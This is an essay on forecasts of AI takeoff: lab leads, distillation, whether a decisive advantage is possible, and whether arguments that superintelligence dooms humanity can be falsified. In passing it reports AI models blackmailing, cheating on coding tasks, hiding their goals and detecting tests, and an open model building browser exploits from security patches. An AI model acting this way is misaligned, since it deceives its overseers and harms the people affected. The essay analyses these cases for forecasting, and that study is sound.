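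Yudkowsky was roughly right about the apple, because separately trained models store what they know in different forms, and nobody can simply copy one model's knowledge of chemistry into another. But a rival company can copy the training methods, train its own model and end up with similar abilities. The forecast of a lead therefore depends mainly on how long that takes.

The grade on code is also less certain than it seems. 1a3orn's examples are improvements that people found and often published, but Yudkowsky was writing about changes an AI makes to itself. Those changes might be harder for anyone else to understand or reuse, and nobody has been able to check yet.

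### How close the laboratories are

In late 2026 the best models are so close that the leader depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. By 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 11 November *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks those two models highest on the index. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and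 biology.

We can roughly convert points into time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, two points a month, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was about a month.

The open-weight lag is a measure of how fast abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. At release, Meta's Llama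 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so these figures don't show a steady trend.

Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the low end of the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in May, when he estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

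The measured lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the real gap.

All of these lags are measured between public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower releases its own immediately, an apparent lag of three months is really six.

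### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Hobbyists were already doing this in 2023 to transfer abilities from GPT-4 to versions of Meta's small LLaMA models. Distillation avoids much of the problem Yudkowsky saw in sharing content, because the developer doesn't need to understand how the stronger model stores information.

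American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Companies also routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much distillation has helped the Chinese developers stay close to the American companies, because those developers also improve their models in other ways.

If distillation is the main reason the followers have kept up, they depend heavily on the leading companies selling access to their best models, and a leading company could widen its lead by ending those sales. If distillation is only one factor, the followers also have methods of their own and would fall back less. Interconnects leans towards this second explanation for at least one model, Kimi K3, released in July. It attributes the model to good work on data, algorithms, training environments and other known ingredients,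 and estimates that it cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

### Would the sharing continue?

Critics of the forecast infer from today's close race that rivals would also keep up after self-improvement starts. Researchers would still change employers and talk to friends, companies would still buy chips from the same few suppliers, and each new product would still show competitors what was possible. AI might also speed up copying. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An AI that can identify a flaw from its patch might also be able to infer a training method from a finished product.

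But a laboratory with a self-improving AI would have new reasons to keep it to itself. Rivals can't distil the model if they can't query it. If AI agents make the discoveries, fewer people know the details, and the agents don't leave to work for rivals. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that competitors share less when they think they are racing for a single prize than when they expect steady returns. Laboratories that copy a technique also need the hardware to use it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

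The current spread of techniques between laboratories is good evidence about a world in which companies sell their best models, and much weaker evidence about one in which they don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that laboratories will become secretive once self-improvement starts. She gives one project a 60 per cent chance of keeping its gains if they do and a 10 per cent chance if they don't, which makes 35 per cent overall. The close race of 2026 supports her 10 per cent estimate but is barely relevant to the 60 per cent one. To lower the overall estimate, a critic would have to show that laboratories would stay open or that secrecy would fail.

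### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since that revolution began, he claimed, the strongest country could several times have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If change came 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and he thought technology projects quite often had leads of that size.

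Kokotajlo argued that the leading project wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use their published ideas as well as its own secrets. He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance of a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

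Christiano objected that an AI project needs chips, energy and many other inputs from the wider economy, so companies that traded would soon outgrow one that used its inventions only in-house. A commenter suggested that a company could sell its AI's services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine. Distillation makes that harder than it looked in 2019, because customers can train their own models on the outputs they buy.

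In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in ideas grows only slightly, and the follower, which also draws on that research, soon needs much less time to cover it.

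He concluded that a decisive advantage is unlikely insofar as many projects share in the takeoff. But he thought a single company with 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. He answered "maybe" when a commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might be the one that matters for dominating others.

### What a three-month lag is worth

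Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another when its AI starts to speed up its progress tenfold. The follower reaches the same point three months later and speeds up tenfold as well. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Both now move equally fast, so the gap stays that large. For comparison, 30 months before December 2026 was June 2024, before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models.

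The follower is never more than three months behind in calendar time. Raschka's method counts the days since someone else reached the same score, and its result would not change even if both laboratories released everything they had.

The same effect appears in the length of task a model can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the doubling took a tenth of the time and the lag remained 4.4 months, the ratio would be 2⁸, or 256. Open models would then be limited to jobs that take a person about a day when closed models could do jobs that take a working year.

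The result depends mostly on when the follower speeds up:

| When the follower speeds up | Lag on the calendar | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching the point where the leader sped up | 3 months | 30 |
| On the same day as the leader | 9 days | 3 |
| On the same day, with most progress public (after a year) | 13 days | 4.2 |
| Never (after a year) | 11 months | 111 |

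The third row is based on Kokotajlo's wind analogy. Every month, public research gives both laboratories nine months' worth of progress, while the leader's own work adds 1 month's worth and the follower's adds 0.9.

A follower would speed up on the same day if the leader sold its AI researcher to everyone or if the breakthrough came from an open-weight model, but it would have to wait the full three months if the leader kept the system in-house and nothing leaked. People who expect a decisive lead are therefore assuming that only the laboratory that achieves the speed-up will have it, while those who expect a close race are assuming that the whole industry soon will. Today's lags were measured while companies were selling their best models, so we can't use them to tell which assumption will hold.

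The speed-up also has to last. If the leader's fast period ended after one month, its lead would peak at 12 months' worth of progress, then fall back to three after the follower had its own fast month. The leader would have to use its advantage before then.

Even 30 months of progress may not be decisive. Kokotajlo's yardstick was 30 years of progress at the pace of the industrial era. If AI were advancing at only that pace before the speed-up, a three-month lag would equal 30 years of progress only if progress became 120 times faster. AI has been advancing faster than most industrial technology did, so the required speed-up is smaller, but whoever has the better model must also turn it into weapons, money or political influence before they can dominate the rest. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lag would equal less than six months of progress at the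 old pace.

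## The charge that catastrophe arguments cannot be falsified

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence by methods like those that companies use today. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people. Nobody has built one, so this conditional forecast is untriggered. Critics complain that nothing that happens before the trigger could ever count against it.

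### What the critics ask for

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. They ask for evidence about training, and say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when developers adjust a network until it behaves well, it ends up with strange preferences that nobody intended. Companies have trained networks this way for years. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, Barnett and colleagues call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

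Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to each new finding. They say the pair did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that the theory had always been compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or made claims too vague to be proven wrong.

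Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, when MIRI announced a new communication strategy. He believed several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. His own estimate was below 20 per cent. He argued that anyone whose model of the world justifies such confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions about the years before the catastrophe, and he knew of no major MIRI prediction that had come true in 20 years.

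The book's online appendix cites six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence, including blackmail by one AI model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. S.K., a LessWrong user who rebutted the essay line by line, offers a stranger case, the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed.

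Part of the charge fails. If the list favours human drives over alien ones, it is evidence against the theory of alien drives, so that theory must predict something. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If they are right, the theory has made a prediction that fits the evidence badly. But Yudkowsky and Soares could have said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and how often they expected to see it, and the critics are right to want that.

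The AI researcher Alex Turner, replying to Barnett's 2024 complaint, said that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident over the years. He argued that if seeing something made them more confident, not seeing it should have made them less confident. Suppose, with invented figures, that the six kinds of misbehaviour had a 0.8 chance of appearing by 2025 under the theory of alien drives and a 0.4 chance under a rival theory. Their appearance doubles the odds in favour of alien drives, but their absence would have cut those odds to a third of what they were. One LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the misbehaviour had appeared. If so, they can't count its appearance as evidence for their theory.

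### Three faults with one name

People call a forecast unfalsifiable when it has any of these faults:

1. It is untestable in principle, because no possible event would count against it. An example is the claim that every AI is secretly hostile, including those that never act on it.
2. It is untestable until too late, because only the catastrophe itself, or its failure to come, can settle the matter.
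3. It is loosely stated, so that present events could test it if the forecaster would say which ones.

The forecast in the book's title is testable in principle. If a company built a superintelligence by today's methods and people were living comfortably alongside it fifty years later, the forecast would be false and billions of people would know it. The forecast is closer to being unconfirmable than unfalsifiable, because nobody would survive to see it come true.

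As Yudkowsky and Soares present it, though, the forecast can't be tested until it is too late. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. Any conditional forecast has a milder form of this fault, because nobody can test its main claim until the condition occurs. This includes the forecast of a decisive lead, though people would probably be around afterwards to record the result. Loose wording is a separate fault that a forecaster can correct today.

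Barnett and colleagues deny that the gap is sharp. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in a similar middle position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people notice problems and fix them. S.K. replies that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that the best models can probably tell when somebody is testing them.

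This reply works well for a short middle stage and less well for a long one. A hostile AI has to judge correctly that it would lose if it acted early, and some would misjudge. Suppose companies deploy 100 different hostile systems, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of moving too early. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is over 99 per cent. With three systems it is only 14 per cent, and a hundred copies of one model might all make the same judgement. A long, quiet middle stage with many different systems would therefore be strong evidence against the pessimists' view. A one-week takeoff would leave little time for a middle stage, so the catastrophe forecast is hardest to test if the forecast of a fast takeoff is right.

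### Predicting the end without the path

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have directly answered the argument in the essay by Barnett and colleagues. Yudkowsky commented under a copy of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, but only about a gift of cryptocurrency and his past changes of mind. The two men's general answer, which predates the essay, is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it.

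A page of the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Someone who plays against it can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The page argues that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal. Another page, *Resources for Part II*, says the book's story of how an AI might wipe out humanity "isn't a prediction", since events could go many other ways.

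In 2024, Barnett called the answer about end points a cop-out, because forecasters usually predict the near future better than the distant future. Readers offered counterexamples, such as a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. A physicist can't say when the atom will decay but can be almost certain that it will decay within an hour. The chance that it lasts through 60 half-lives is 1/2⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion.

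So some end points are easier to predict than the path to them. But the physicist's theory also predicts something about the path, namely that of a million such atoms, about half will be left after one minute. One commenter gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth and may have no idea what colour it is, but can usually say where in the sky it will appear on the way. The critics want the pessimists to make similar predictions about the path to catastrophe.

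Barnett agreed that such end points exist but said nobody had shown him a good reason to think AI has one. He asked why people and AIs would be playing a game with a single winner, whether the AI would want to win it, and whether winning meant killing everyone or just owning more. The Stockfish example also supports only half of the catastrophe forecast, because it suggests that a superintelligence would reach its goal but not that the goal would be bad. Stockfish wins because its programmers designed it to win. The claim that AIs acquire unintended goals is about training, which people can study now.

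Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in his March 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a fund has paid investors 144 per cent of their money after two years. An epistemologist suspects a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, but can't say whether it will collapse within the next two years. The fund's spokesperson calls this theory unfalsifiable. The epistemologist replies that if one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute only the second belief, but that is no reason to assume that every coin in the street always lands heads.

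This is true of a single toss. After ten heads in a row, however, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024 towards the coin that always lands heads, so the belief in a fair coin could be tested too, though only gradually. Similarly, someone who suspects a Ponzi scheme doesn't have to wait for it to collapse, because an auditor can check whether the fund owns any investments. Barnett and colleagues are in effect asking for such a check, whereas the spokesperson demands a date. A reader who later reviewed the dialogue could find nobody who had made the spokesperson's argument about AI in 2024.

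In the dialogue, one of Yudkowsky's characters sketches stages in which AIs first talk openly about silly plans to wipe out humanity, companies then train them to stop talking about it, and later AIs become clever enough to hide their goals. At that point, a dangerous AI would look just like a safe one from outside. Forecasters could turn the earlier stages into dated interim predictions with probabilities, but the character offers them only as an oversimplified possibility.

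### The growing fire

In a 2023 argument on LessWrong, 1a3orn, who later graded the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, wrote that if someone's understanding of intelligence yields a 99 per cent chance of doom, it should also yield some firm predictions before then. Another participant, apparently Kokotajlo (he mentioned a scenario of AI's future he had published two years earlier), replied with an analogy in which a dog sits in a burning room. Somebody warns the dog that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will burn to death. The predictions about the fire could turn out false. If they come true, they count against anyone who said the fire would go out, but not against someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive.

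Kokotajlo thought that, about a decade earlier, the pessimists had made many predictions of this kind. They expected AI to reach human level within their lifetimes, to act as an agent and not just a tool, and to be one general system instead of a collection of separate ones. They also expected companies to race and sacrifice safety. Another commenter replied that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had predicted much of this in the 1990s. 1a3orn agreed that these successes weren't specific to MIRI.

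A calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence the successes provide. Suppose that someone in 2013 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would stall, 10 per cent that powerful AI would arrive and cause a catastrophe, and 30 per cent that it would arrive safely. Suppose also that the rapid progress since then had a probability of 0.2 if AI was going to stall and 0.8 otherwise. Given that progress, the three chances become 27, 18 and 55 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe has nearly doubled, so the pessimists' successful predictions do count in their favour against rivals who expected AI to stall. But the chance of a catastrophe if powerful AI arrives is still 25 per cent, so the progress adds no support for the conditional forecast in the book's title.

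The picture of the fire is also more persuasive than it should be. People believe the last warning, that the dog will burn, because they know what many earlier fires did, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

Kokotajlo mainly argued that the problem of falsifiability applies equally to both sides. If two groups expect the same events over the next few years, neither can cite those events against the other, and "a superintelligence would be safe" is as untested as "a superintelligence would kill everyone". This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a test as a refutation of the pessimists alone, but not to 1a3orn, who was asking where a 99 per cent probability comes from. If both sides expected the evidence, it doesn't change either side's probability, so someone at 99 per cent and someone at 1 per cent both need another reason for being so sure.

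### Where the starting probability comes from

If the present evidence doesn't decide the matter, the result depends on the prior, the probability that each side starts with. Barnett and colleagues compare friendly AIs to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. Yudkowsky's fund example has the same structure but supports the opposite conclusion. Poisoners and generous people both hand out cookies, and fraudulent and honest funds both pay their early investors, so the behaviour isn't evidence for either explanation. People eat the cookies because poisoners are extremely rare, but they should avoid the fund because honest funds that return 20 per cent every year are extremely rare. Each side has chosen an example in which the reader already knows the prior.

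Nobody knows the prior probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and estimates depend mostly on what it is compared with. Barnett and colleagues compare AI with cars, planes and electricity, which people made safer by using them and fixing what went wrong. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. A commenter under the essay compares AI with early humans, who were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, then spread havoc across the globe. Someone who starts from that comparison would find a safe outcome extraordinary.

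Another commenter there argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. But some of the premises, such as those about what training does to a network's goals, are empirical, and valid reasoning from them doesn't make them more certain.

When theories fit the same narrow set of data, Yudkowsky advises asking which is more probable given everything else people know, and arguing about the details. One way to do that is to break the forecast into separate questions. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Suppose a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, and a forecaster gives each bad answer the same probability,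 conditional on the ones before it. Her overall probability reaches 95 per cent only if she puts each above 98 per cent, and it falls below 1 per cent only if she puts each below about 22 per cent. If she puts each at 50 per cent, the overall probability is 12.5 per cent, which is far from certain doom but still a very large risk.

### Betting on an outcome nobody survives

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to grade it, which removes the usual incentive for honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of extinction is d and announces x. If people survive, they record a quadratic loss of x², and otherwise no loss is recorded. Her expected recorded loss is (1 − d)x², which is smallest when x is 0, whatever she believes. A forecaster who cared only about her published score would therefore announce that extinction was impossible even if she thought it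 90 per cent likely. Survivors would also see only the extinction forecasts that failed.

Ordinary bets have the same problem, since a pessimist who wins can't collect. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first and the pessimist to repay more later if the world is still there. Vasco Grilo posted a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum and discussed such a bet in the comments with a user called nonn, who suggested receiving $1,000 in 2026 and repaying $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035.

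Grilo calculated that, without a bet, his $1,000 would grow to about $1,920 in nine years if shares grew by 7.5 per cent a year. He also allowed for a 25 per cent chance that nonn wouldn't pay, so he needed a winning bet to return 1.92/0.75, or 2.56 times his money. They moved towards a version in which nonn would owe $2,000 multiplied by the growth of a global share fund up to the end of 2034. Then nonn, who was busy, put off the decision.

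The terms show how far apart two people's estimates must be for both to accept the bet. Let d now be the chance that money will no longer matter by the end of 2034. Suppose that, if money were certain to go on mattering, nonn would value spending the $1,000 at once exactly as much as leaving it in the fund until the end of 2034. The bet is then worth taking for nonn only if 2(1 − d) is less than 1, so d has to be above 50 per cent. Grilo gains on average only if 2 × 0.75 × (1 − d) is more than 1, so for him d has to be below 33 per cent. At other multiples, two people at 20 and 80 per cent could agree on anything between 1.67 and 5, but two people at 35 and 45 per cent couldn't agree on any multiple, because the risk of default outweighs their disagreement.

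But nonn wanted the money early because it would be worthless if everyone was dead or if AI had made everyone immensely rich. The bet is therefore about when AI will transform the world, not about whether it will kill anyone. An optimist who expects unlimited wealth by 2034 should turn down the bet too.

People who disagree about the catastrophe have to bet on something that comes before it. The 2023 exchange about the fire began under a post suggesting that OpenAI stake its reputation on a public, testable claim about its ability to control its AI, one whose failure would be too obvious to deny. The post's author considered this extremely unrealistic. 1a3orn pointed out that the pessimists could make surprising, testable predictions without OpenAI's help. Open Philanthropy funded a project in which a group of sceptics and a group of people worried about AI spent eight weeks looking for the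 events, mostly due by 2030, that would change their minds the most. The Olympiad forecast was a test of this general kind, but it mainly tested how fast AI was improving.

A better test would concern what training does to an AI's goals. For example, the two sides might ask whether, by the end of 2028, an outside evaluator will catch a widely used model hiding a harmful plan during ordinary work, rather than in a scenario designed to elicit one. Suppose they agree beforehand that the chance of this is 70 per cent if the pessimists' theory is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong. If it happens, someone who gave the theory a 20 per cent chance of being right should raise that estimate to 47 per cent. If it doesn't, someone who gave it 80 per cent should drop to 60. Three independent tests of the same strength, all with the same result, would raise the first person's estimate above 90 per cent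 or lower the second's below 20.

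## When a theory may be repaired after a surprise

Some of the adjustments scientists have made to their theories after surprises have led to discoveries. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares adjust their theory after each new finding, but the force of that complaint depends on whether those adjustments are good ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to work out how to tell a good repair from an excuse.

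### Hard core and protective belt

Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will say beforehand what observation would make them give it up. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, objected that some of Newton's followers could not have named such an observation. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. His followers kept the theory anyway, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

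Lakatos proposed grading whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of claims, which its supporters refuse to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A programme also has a protective belt of other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends their light. When an observation disagrees with the theory, supporters change an assumption in the belt and leave the core alone.

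Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines an astronomer who sees a planet stray slightly from its predicted path. He suggests that a small, unknown planet is pulling on it, works out where that planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If nobody finds the planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts Newton's theory, but each of his repairs predicts something that nobody had reason to look for before.

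Lakatos called a series of repairs to a theory progressive if each new version predicts more than the last, the new predictions are surprising, and observers confirm at least some of them. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time after both men had died. Lakatos called a series degenerating if the repairs only explain failures after they happen. His example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after the revolution there.

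Chemists spent about a century on a repair that, for much of that time, looked like an excuse. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, counting hydrogen as 1. He knew that many measurements disagreed, and he blamed impure samples. Chlorine, for example, was repeatedly measured at about 35.5. His followers tried to purify the elements better, and they discredited one accepted method of purification after another. Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared that the idea had no foundation. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that the measured weights might be averages, but his theories about how to separate the components turned out to be false.

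After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that two pure elements can differ in weight yet behave identically in every chemical reaction, so no chemical method could have separated them. About three quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have a weight of 35 and the rest 37, which gives an average weight of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. So Prout's followers were right that chlorine was a mixture but wrong about how to separate it.

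### Repairs to both theories of takeoff

To apply this standard to fast takeoff, somebody has to say what the theory's hard core is. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, lets historians identify the core with hindsight and even improve on what the founders wrote. For example, he would include electron spin in Niels Bohr's 1913 programme, although Bohr may not have thought of it then. This is fairly safe for a finished episode, but in a live dispute it lets supporters move each claim out of the core once it has failed.

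On a fair reading, the core of the 2008 posts is that once AI does the work of improving AI, the gains compound, quickly carry it far beyond human ability, and stay mostly with the project that started first. The small team in a basement, the desktop computer and the incompatible designs then belong to the protective belt. Yudkowsky drew a similar line in December 2008, when he said that his core argument would survive a takeoff of two years instead of one week. A critic who puts the small team in the core can say the programme has nearly failed, but has to explain why a company with 100,000 chips couldn't do what Yudkowsky described.

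Hanson and Christiano disagree about a lot, but they too share a core view that AI's power grows through many improvements, spread across an economy and visible to everyone, so no project leaps from modest to overwhelming ability. Their programme has needed about as many repairs.

| Programme | Repair | Stated before the event? | New prediction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Powerful AI first needs huge computers | No | Once AI does the research, the hardware needed for a given ability falls much faster | No clear test |
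| Fast takeoff | Several laboratories are close together beforehand | Yes, in 2014 | The gap in ability widens when one of them speeds up first | Not seen |
| Fast takeoff | AI is useful before takeoff | Partly, in 2008 and 2021 | World growth stays normal until late; mediocre self-improvement lasts a month at most | Growth is normal; the stage may already have lasted over a year |
| Fast takeoff | The trigger comes later | No | None, unless the new date has its own basis | Nothing to test |
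| Gradualist | AI comes before brain emulations | No | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Not settled |
| Gradualist | Jumps happen in neglected fields | After Go, but before the Olympiad | No jumps in fields with heavy investment | Mostly holding |
| Gradualist | A smooth takeoff can fail the doubling test | Yes | AI revenue multiplies steadily, without a leap | Not settled |

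Yudkowsky says today's computers are enormous because researchers aren't clever enough to manage with less. He gave this explanation after the fact, since nobody on his side had forecast such computers. But it does imply a new prediction. If an AI supplies the missing cleverness, the hardware needed for a given level of ability should fall sharply. An evaluator could measure that hardware each year and compare how fast it falls with how fast human researchers reduced it before.

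Bostrom's theory needed less repair to account for how close the leading laboratories are. He had explained in 2014 that several projects could start close together and one could still gain a decisive lead, provided that takeoff was short. His explanation also implies a prediction that can be checked before any full takeoff. If one laboratory doubles its pace and its rival reaches the same point three months later, the first laboratory will by then be ahead by six months' worth of progress at the old pace. So far the leading laboratories keep overtaking one another, and nobody has observed such a gap. But if they are all speeding up at about the same time, the prediction's condition hasn't been met.

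Raemon suggests that self-improvement might start among several strong rivals and give none of them a decisive advantage. This is a different kind of change because it gives up part of the hard core. Someone who accepts it may still expect a fast takeoff, but can't present that expectation as a defence of the 2008 forecast.

In 2008 and 2021, Yudkowsky named useful AI as something his theory allowed but did not lead him to expect, so he had partly prepared for it. He also expected economic growth to stay normal until very late, and so far it has. Lakatos would not be impressed, because growth was normal before AI too. He wrote that a dropped stone is no success for Newton's theory, however often it falls. Yudkowsky's prediction would be much more impressive if AI took over most office work and the world economy still grew by 3 per cent a year, because Christiano's theory practically rules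 that out.

The prediction that mediocre self-improvement lasts a month at most is harder to defend. A supporter could reply that today's AI doesn't yet count as improving itself, but unless she also says what the mediocre stage will look like, she is explaining away a failure without making a new prediction.

Yudkowsky gave no date in 2008, so he had no date to revise. When a forecaster did name a date, as Good did, replacing it with "later" adds nothing that anyone can check. Halley's date was useful because he had calculated it from part of the comet's path, and other astronomers could check the calculation. A forecaster who bases a new date on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete also commits to a task length for next year, which others can check.

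When Hanson's expectations about brain emulations and Cyc went wrong, gradualists kept the economics but replaced the technology. Neural networks were far ahead of emulations by the time Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018, so this change also came after the surprise. But the new version included a precise prediction about a four-year doubling of world output, which the old one lacked.

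Christiano explained the sudden jump in Go by the lack of earlier investment, but only after it happened. He then applied the same explanation to theorem proving before any AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so he didn't make it up to excuse that result. He still gave gold only an 8 per cent chance, so his explanation was consistent with the surprise but didn't lead him to expect it.

The same explanation implies that jumps should be rare in fields where companies spend a great deal, and few fields attract more money than language model training. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026, which looks like a counterexample. But capability indices show no matching break, and a gradualist can answer that Christiano's argument was always about how useful AI is. That answer seems fair, since his case rests on what investors will pay for, but it isn't available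 to a gradualist who cited a smooth loss curve as support before 2026.

Christiano also conceded that a smooth takeoff might fail his test, and he did so before anyone could run it on the world economy. The concession lets his core theory survive if his best-known forecast fails, but it meant raising his probability of a fast takeoff. The repaired theory still rules out some outcomes, such as AI revenue going from $100 billion to $10 trillion in a single year, which no model of steady tripling or quadrupling could explain.

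By Lakatos's standard, neither programme is clearly degenerating, and neither has much confirmed success from its repairs. The gradualists' best success of the kind he admired came from their original theory. Hanson expected AI designs to converge and sharing to become easier, while Yudkowsky expected sharing to become harder. The fast-takeoff programme is at a disadvantage because several of its predictions concern what happens once self-improvement is under way, so nobody can confirm them before then. That is a reason to be patient with the programme, but not to give it credit in the meantime.

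### How long to wait

Lakatos and his friend Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, disagreed about how patient people should be with a theory. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. Lakatos's standard therefore has practical force only if it has a time limit. But Lakatos had asked Popper's followers why people should not wait a little longer, and the same question applies to any time limit. Feyerabend called the standard a "verbal ornament" because, without a limit, nobody knows when to apply it.

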